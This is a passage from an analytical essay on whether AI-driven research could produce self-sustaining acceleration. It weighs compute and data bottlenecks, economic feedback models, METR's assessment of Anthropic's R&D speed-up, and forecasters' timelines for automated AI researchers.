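The sample in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also leaves out closed models whose training compute is unknown, though the author expects this to make the estimate too low. Some of the steepest results depend on a single model, Grok 3.

How impressive an agent's work looks depends on which rate it is compared with. The 11 per cent that Karpathy's agent saved on nanochat equals about three months of progress at the slowest of these rates, but only ten days at the rate of 60-fold a year.

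### Could research run short of compute?

More AI agents can produce more ideas, but testing them still takes chips. How much this limits the gains depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. Careful researchers can design a better test, spot a bug before a run starts, or learn from a small model what others would test on a large one. But if every idea eventually needs a large run, the extra agents will end up waiting for chips.

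Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the relationship with a formula that economists use for any two inputs. If labour and compute have equal weight, it is:

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how readily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0 research needs the two in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is the square root of compute times the square root of labour. Suppose that both start at 1 and only labour grows:

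| σ | Relationship | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed proportions | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Poor substitutes | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | Good substitutes | 4.6 | about 330 |

When σ is below 1, adding labour can raise output only up to a ceiling. With σ at 0.5, even infinitely many agents would only double output. Above 1 there is no ceiling, but with compute fixed, output always grows by a smaller proportion than labour.

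Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. In their first calculation, companies used 2.58 per cent more compute per employee for each 1 per cent fall in the relative price of compute. This makes σ 2.58, which suggests that agents could get around a shortage of chips.

The second calculation counts experiments instead of raw compute. A company with ten times as much research compute can run no more full-size experiments than before if its largest model also takes ten times as much compute to train. By this measure, experiments became more expensive, because frontier models grew faster than compute became cheaper. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value that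 corresponds to fixed proportions.

So the same four companies provide evidence for both answers, and the data, 27 observations with one for each company and year, is too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that share would affect the results only if the true share changed over time. The assumption especially weakens the second calculation, because it makes the number of full-size experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, in which final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

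The first result also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but only a σ below 1 would imply a ceiling.

Most of the direct evidence comes from small models. METR interviewed two speedrun contributors, each of whom had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." In RSI Arena, agents' progress was unrelated to the chip-hours they used. Both cases are weak evidence about a company whose experiments each take thousands of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model but warns that compute could still hold back progress.

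Agents also compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless total research compute also grows, running more agents leaves less compute for testing their ideas.

### Do the biggest gains appear only at large scale?

Good ideas could also go unnoticed for lack of compute. To find out which inventions had made training more efficient, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced components of a small modern transformer with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components saved less than a factor of two. Going back to an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, raised the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the savings from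 the individual changes would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so separate improvements don't always combine as predictably as those on nanochat did.

None of this comes close to the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the period since 2012. To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at an easy target loss to 29 times at a harder one. If the trend holds up to about 10²² operations, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, moving from an LSTM to an early transformer would give a gain of 352 times.

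A second gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between the size of the model and the amount of text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had recommended that developers put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that model size and the amount of text should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, had improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 by 2023. All the other improvements they count contributed a factor of only 2.6. Together, the gains multiply to a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two gains that grow with scale account for 88 per cent of that total.

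These numbers depend on a long extrapolation, since none of the transformers in the experiments had more than 29 million weights. Another version of the abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the total as 6,930, which shows how sensitive the estimate is. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only about a fifth of all gains, or nearly two years of progress, while Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer gives a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but the finding that some inventions help mainly in large training runs seems well supported.

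Agents that test ideas on small models may reject methods that would work better at larger scales. For example, a method might need 25 per cent more compute than the old one in a run of 10¹⁷ operations, but its relative efficiency might grow by half with every tenfold increase in scale. At 10²² operations it would be about six times as efficient as the old method, but a keep-or-discard loop working at the small scale would reject it.

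The transformer would have passed a small-scale test, because it was already much better than an LSTM in small runs. Chinchilla scaling might have failed one, because the old and new scaling rules perform about equally well at the sizes the OpenAI researchers tested. Those small experiments were one reason the researchers got the old rule wrong, and an agent that worked only at those sizes could easily have made the same mistake.

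Agents can reduce the risk by testing each idea at several sizes and extrapolating the trend, as researchers do. That takes more compute than a single small test, and the trend may change beyond the largest size tested. Testing at scale therefore seems unavoidable in principle, but how large the test must be depends on the researcher's skill.

Scale also helps explain why estimates of progress disagree. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that all use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each token. Only the size of the models changes, yet their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63 per cent every year. The same models show no progress relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient.

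If efficiency gains depend on growing compute, a system that had to improve itself on a fixed number of chips might soon get stuck. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = compute × the smaller of efficiency and compute

With compute fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. A good counterargument is that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected ever larger runs. If chips stopped getting more plentiful, people and agents would have a reason to look for methods that do more with small runs, as university laboratories already do. We can't tell from history how many such methods exist, because the best-funded researchers have had little reason to look for them.

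### Will training data run out?

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, on current trends, developers would be training on roughly the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. This limit would mainly hold back the development of more capable models, because a developer who wants to reach an existing level of performance with less compute can reuse the data that was enough the first time.

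For more capable models, the usual reply is that better methods let them learn more from the same data. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the text, the existing corpus is effectively twice as large. Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude from this that data won't become a bottleneck.

The researcher Beren Millidge argues almost the reverse, that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". On this view, developers saved compute largely by choosing better text and paying for better post-training data. The largest single saving in nanochat's early history did come from a change of dataset. Gundlach and colleagues mention a study attributing a tenfold gain to one new dataset, though most older web datasets in that study were within a factor of three of one another.

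If Millidge is right, some past gains will be hard to repeat. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, since a developer can only remove the low-quality text once. They are more hopeful about post-training, where AI systems could help to design new tasks. *Absolute Zero* showed that a model can learn from programming problems it sets itself, and developers seem able to avoid model collapse by keeping their old data. The supply of model-generated training data could be practically unlimited in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. It is much less clear what would replace human text on subjects without such a check.

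Current models also need far more text than a person reads in a lifetime. This seems to be a result of today's methods, and nobody has shown that a better method couldn't learn from much less.

### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models already help improve themselves, but he expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He gives three reasons.

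His first reason is that agents are good at raising a single score, whereas building a leading model means balancing many. A lower loss doesn't necessarily make a model more useful, and he thinks over 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He also recalls that automated searches for better models caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job. RSI Arena weakens this argument a little, since all ten of its agents built working general assistants without knowing which tests they would face. But those assistants copied a kind of product that already existed, and such an experiment doesn't reach the last few per cent of performance.

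Lambert also doubts that large numbers of agents can work usefully on one problem. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four agents and something out of 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents based on similar models also tend to propose similar ideas. Several experiments support this second point, including Athanor, where all four agents chose the same dataset within an hour. But agents can assign tasks to other agents, and a company could train some of them to think differently, so the lack of variety may be temporary. No public experiment has yet shown how to overcome it.

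Lambert's last reason is that people decide who gets the compute. Companies have to raise the money for it and then choose between competing projects, and they are unlikely to let AI systems direct billions of dollars of research without supervision. Lambert thinks this friction is small but expects it never to go away.

Anthropic's code review bottleneck is an example of friction inside a company. Anthropic could remove the bottleneck by letting models review the code, but it would then depend on automatic tests to separate real gains from false ones, and such tests have often failed to do this.

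These limits come mostly from habit and a lack of trust rather than anything fundamental, so they could ease quickly if agents proved reliable. Lambert would probably answer that a deeper problem remains. He doubts that agents that excel at small refinements will find the next fundamentally new approach, and the speedrun evidence so far supports him.

### Chips and power

Better code gets more out of existing chips but doesn't produce new ones. This hardly matters for a fixed goal, because doubling training efficiency is as good as doubling the number of chips. The number of chips matters when a method works only in a larger run, or when thousands of agents need chips to test their ideas.

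According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's total AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. Training runs can't grow faster than total capacity forever, because each would take up a larger share of the world's chips than the last.

Factories, power stations and data centres take years to build. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The size of the economy could also limit spending if AI doesn't raise productivity fast enough to pay for the next generation of chips.

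More capable AI could earn money to buy more chips and could help design new ones, but both routes are much slower than editing a training script. An agent can try a new optimiser setting in five minutes, while a new chip design has to be manufactured before anyone can train a model on it.

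## Could the gains sustain themselves, and when do forecasters expect it?

Even a company with enough chips and capable agents could see its gains shrink from year to year. Better training produces models that are better at research, but each improvement leaves fewer easy ones to find. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger, and Cunningham and colleagues express this as a condition that researchers could in principle check against data.

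### The feedback model

In their equations, training efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. Past improvements directly change how hard the next ones are to find, usually making them harder. More efficient training also produces a more capable model from the same compute, and a more capable model finds improvements faster.

The strength of each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. If a model that is 1 per cent more capable finds efficiency gains 0.5 per cent faster, that link has an elasticity of 0.5. Elasticities along a route multiply, and the results for separate routes add up. Let *A* stand for efficiency, *C* for capability and *Ȧ* for the amount of efficiency gained per year. Acceleration then sustains itself if:

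(elasticity of Ȧ to A) + (elasticity of Ȧ to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

The threshold is 1 because growth at a constant percentage rate requires larger and larger yearly gains. If efficiency is 10, a gain of 1 in a year is 10 per cent growth. Once efficiency reaches 20, the same growth rate requires a gain of 2. The yearly gain must therefore increase in proportion to efficiency to keep the growth rate constant, and by more than that to raise it. The condition assumes that the number of researchers, the chips and all other outside inputs stay fixed.

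Take two cases with invented values. In both, the direct elasticity is 0.4, and a 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes models 0.8 per cent more capable. They differ only in how much capability helps research:

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.80

0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12

With a total of 0.80, the growth rate falls by about 13 per cent each time efficiency doubles, so progress continues but slows. With a total of 1.12, the growth rate rises by about 9 per cent at each doubling. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take 11 months and the third about 10. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 12.5 years, so in theory efficiency would become infinite by then. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. They don't expect the elasticities to stay constant, so an acceleration that sustains itself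 today could still stall later.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

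They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, the score rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of 2.7. They assume that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute, so the last number is 6.5. The middle number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15 per cent.

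No study measures this directly, so the estimate of the actual figure is rough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, together with Anthropic's first coding agent, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. In the meantime, Anthropic's engineers had come to report that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is:

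4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

This gives 9 per cent per point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold. Meeting the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a roughly tenfold gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining but think it is getting stronger.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues say so, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) also criticised a similar survey in an Anthropic risk report in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Engineering is only part of research, so by Amdahl's law research as a whole speeds up by less than engineering does.

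Averaging over the whole period has the opposite effect, because most of the productivity gain seems to have come late, so the latest points on the index were probably worth more than 9 per cent each. The calculation also combines figures for two different models, since the fourfold gain refers to Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points to Opus 4.8.

A bigger problem is that the threshold is about as uncertain as the estimate. In the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. If efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. The threshold would also rise if research effort has grown faster than assumed. This is likely for recent months,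 because the calculation ignores the rapidly growing compute that companies use to run agents.

In a note for METR, two contributors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress, and they don't think the evidence rules out a long and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate this link from spending instead of surveys. They model the research done by AI as C^γ × K, where K is the compute that runs the AI and γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, one more index point raises research effort by γ times the share of the research budget spent on running AI. Existing estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend about half their research budgets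 on running AI to reach the threshold, and the actual share is probably much lower. This supports the survey-based conclusion, although the estimates of γ come from 2023 research.

Companies could settle much of this by publishing numbers they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models since 2024 and for a breakdown of research spending into staff, data, experiments and running AI. They also ask what share of technical advances AI systems produce. A randomised trial would give the best evidence on productivity. To learn how well researchers and compute can replace each other, companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

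### Large speed-ups that don't sustain themselves

In the feedback model, full automation raises the speed of research at one moment, and the elasticities determine how that speed changes afterwards. The model therefore separates the question of whether machines can design machines from whether an explosion would follow, whereas Good inferred the explosion directly from that ability.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that efficiency has been tripling every year, that the total elasticity is 0.8, and that full automation suddenly makes research ten times as fast. Efficiency would then rise more than 300-fold in the first year. The growth rate would fall from the first day, but it would take about four years to return to tripling per year, and by then efficiency would have grown 100,000-fold. Practical limits would presumably take effect long before that. But a speed-up that fades can still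 be enormous, so the finding that feedback is below the threshold gives little reassurance about the effects of automation.

Self-sustaining acceleration could also begin without full automation and without anyone noticing. With a total elasticity of 1.12, acceleration sustains itself, but if efficiency tripled in a year, its growth rate would rise by only about 14 per cent over that year, which is too little to detect reliably in data this noisy.

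Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts". Agents may quickly improve the parts of training that are easy to test, such as kernels, until most of the remaining cost comes from parts they can't improve. They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, since AI systems might get rapidly better at optimising training code, and so sustain an acceleration in efficiency, without getting much better at work that has no clear score. AI systems would then be improving their own training efficiency while changing the rest of the economy far less than people usually imagine.

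The calibration leaves out the slower financial loop, in which revenue from better models pays for more chips. Including it could push the total above 1 even if the research loop alone is below 1.

### Has progress already sped up?

Public data show no dramatic change in the pace of progress. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The trend since 2024 has been 14 or 15 points a year.

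Anthropic has set a warning threshold for when AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. But the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

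The strongest evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Their central result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this.

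Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. On this estimate, AI alone accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, which would make progress 1.7 times as fast. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year. But it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people.

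In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the warning threshold in July, although Anthropic said in August that they had not.

The rise in scores seems fairly solid, at least for the kinds of task benchmarks measure, but it depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate hasn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. This may explain why Epoch AI's public trend looks steady.

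The 80 per cent is much harder to assess. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but that METR thinks they can't explain why it lasted. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano disagree. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites their finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up, and adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with the leading companies.

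Outsiders can't resolve this dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replies that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. The company therefore had a financial interest in the result, though that doesn't make METR wrong.

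Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while METR's estimate is that overall progress is only 1.7 times as fast. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) explains that the two numbers should differ because AI speeds up research work but does not directly supply more chips or data. Suppose that half of all progress comes from compute, which contributes as much as before, and half from better methods. Methods then have to improve 2.4 times as fast to make total progress 1.7 times as fast. If research output grows only with the square root of labour, as in the Cobb-Douglas case, this takes 5.8 times as much labour. With these invented shares, the staff's estimate is about twice the required figure, which is a believable degree of exaggeration.

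The same poll is relevant to the calibration because staff had reported about half as large a gain a few months earlier, when they used Claude Mythos 5. At 15 per cent per point, productivity doubles in about five points, so the latest step exceeded the threshold if the two models are less than five points apart. This assumes that the staff's answers are accurate, and they came from interviews and informal polls on a messaging platform.

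Even if METR is right about everything, its result doesn't show that the acceleration would sustain itself if inputs stopped growing. Anthropic's training compute grew throughout the period, and its spending on experiments and agents presumably did too.

Data from other companies looks less dramatic. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, interpreted OpenAI's September figures as showing that its agents' performance on real research tasks was roughly flat. In November, using updated figures from OpenAI and similar ones from Google, he estimated that agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the capabilities index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. From June to October, OpenAI's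 figure grew far more slowly than the best-known forecasts implied.

Part of the gap comes from the definition of task length. The benchmarks count the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Researchers also presumably give better models vaguer and harder tasks, which would hold down success rates even as the models improved. Neither point fully explains the slow growth that Naam found. His figures are a good reason not to treat the index as a measure of how much research AI can do alone, but they are weaker evidence about how much faster people work with its help.

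A more direct measure may become available. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published how its pretraining perplexity has improved over time and proposed that other companies do the same. Perplexity falls with more compute as well as with better methods, so companies would also have to publish their training compute for anyone to calculate efficiency from it.

### What forecasters expect

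Few forecasts are about training efficiency itself. The closest is from a METR pilot study of August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute, which combines training compute with efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records). If the index rises in step with effective compute, as the calibration assumes, METR's later figure of 1.9 for Anthropic is well below three, though the top of its range is close. That figure covers only one company, not the whole field.

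Other forecasters predict when AI will be able to do certain kinds of work. In May 2026 Jack Clark estimated a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 some system could "autonomously build its own successor". His forecast is about ability, so it could come true even if companies kept people in charge. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target rather than a forecast. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying rapid self-improvement is not necessarily "an outcome we should pursue".

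A September 2026 paper with 22 authors is more tentative. Some of its extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a much broader question in April and May 2026. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

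| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| The paper with 22 authors | September 2026 | Automation of research projects lasting months | Possibly by mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
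| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, as defined above | Median year 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project, a group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has changed its forecast dates several times. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75 per cent. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it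 for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

METR's assessment then prompted a much larger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

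They reached the new date by several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and extending staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their older, more elaborate model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and the median date among those is February 2027.

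The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks, because they depend heavily on data about one company. Even with its most aggressive settings, the elaborate model had also given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and if the model was wrong, relying on its remaining simulations seems risky. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out why it failed.

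The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz notes that he had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Where the forecasters disagree

The AI Futures Project and Naam disagree about whether progress on benchmarks carries over to real research. The Project's forecasts treat the capabilities index as a guide to how much research AI can do, while Naam thinks real work is too messy for that connection to hold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses the feedback model to argue that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. With the threshold at 15 per cent, this would mean each index point currently adds 1.5 to 3 per cent to research productivity, compared with the 9 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues calculate. Over 16 points, Naam's figures amount to a total gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times,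 close to the lower results of METR's survey of technical workers. A good measurement of productivity inside the companies would do much to settle this.

Clark and Peter Bentley disagree about whether better software is enough. Clark's forecast would come true if a system designed and trained a better model on existing chips. Bentley would also require better hardware and exhaustive real-world tests. He also told Live Science that self-improving programs have existed for decades, because evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning both refine a system through feedback. That is a fair objection to calling the idea new, but those older systems did not write training code for their successors.

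OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher assumes that systems built on its current approach can do open-ended research. Alliancy reported in September 2026 that the AI researcher Yann LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the broader consequences that OpenAI expects would not follow, though agents might still make language models much cheaper to train without discovering what should replace them.

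The gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is too wide for definitions alone to explain. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone at least as demanding as the panel's AGI. It assumes that automated AI research would quickly produce systems good at everything else. The panel's later dates make sense if progress in AI research spreads slowly to other occupations, or if AI research is itself hard to automate. The panel also answered months before METR's assessment appeared, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

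Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project accept much the same evidence but disagree about how much a single report should change a forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He warns that small changes in an exponential growth rate produce large changes in the predicted date.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, disagree about whether small gains will lead to large ones. Thickstun told the Associated Press that experiments in which models train other models have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Aguirre thinks AI companies are now much closer to such leaps, and he cites Anthropic's charts of the share of research work that AI does. However, that share could approach 100 per cent even if the research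 produced no important new ideas.
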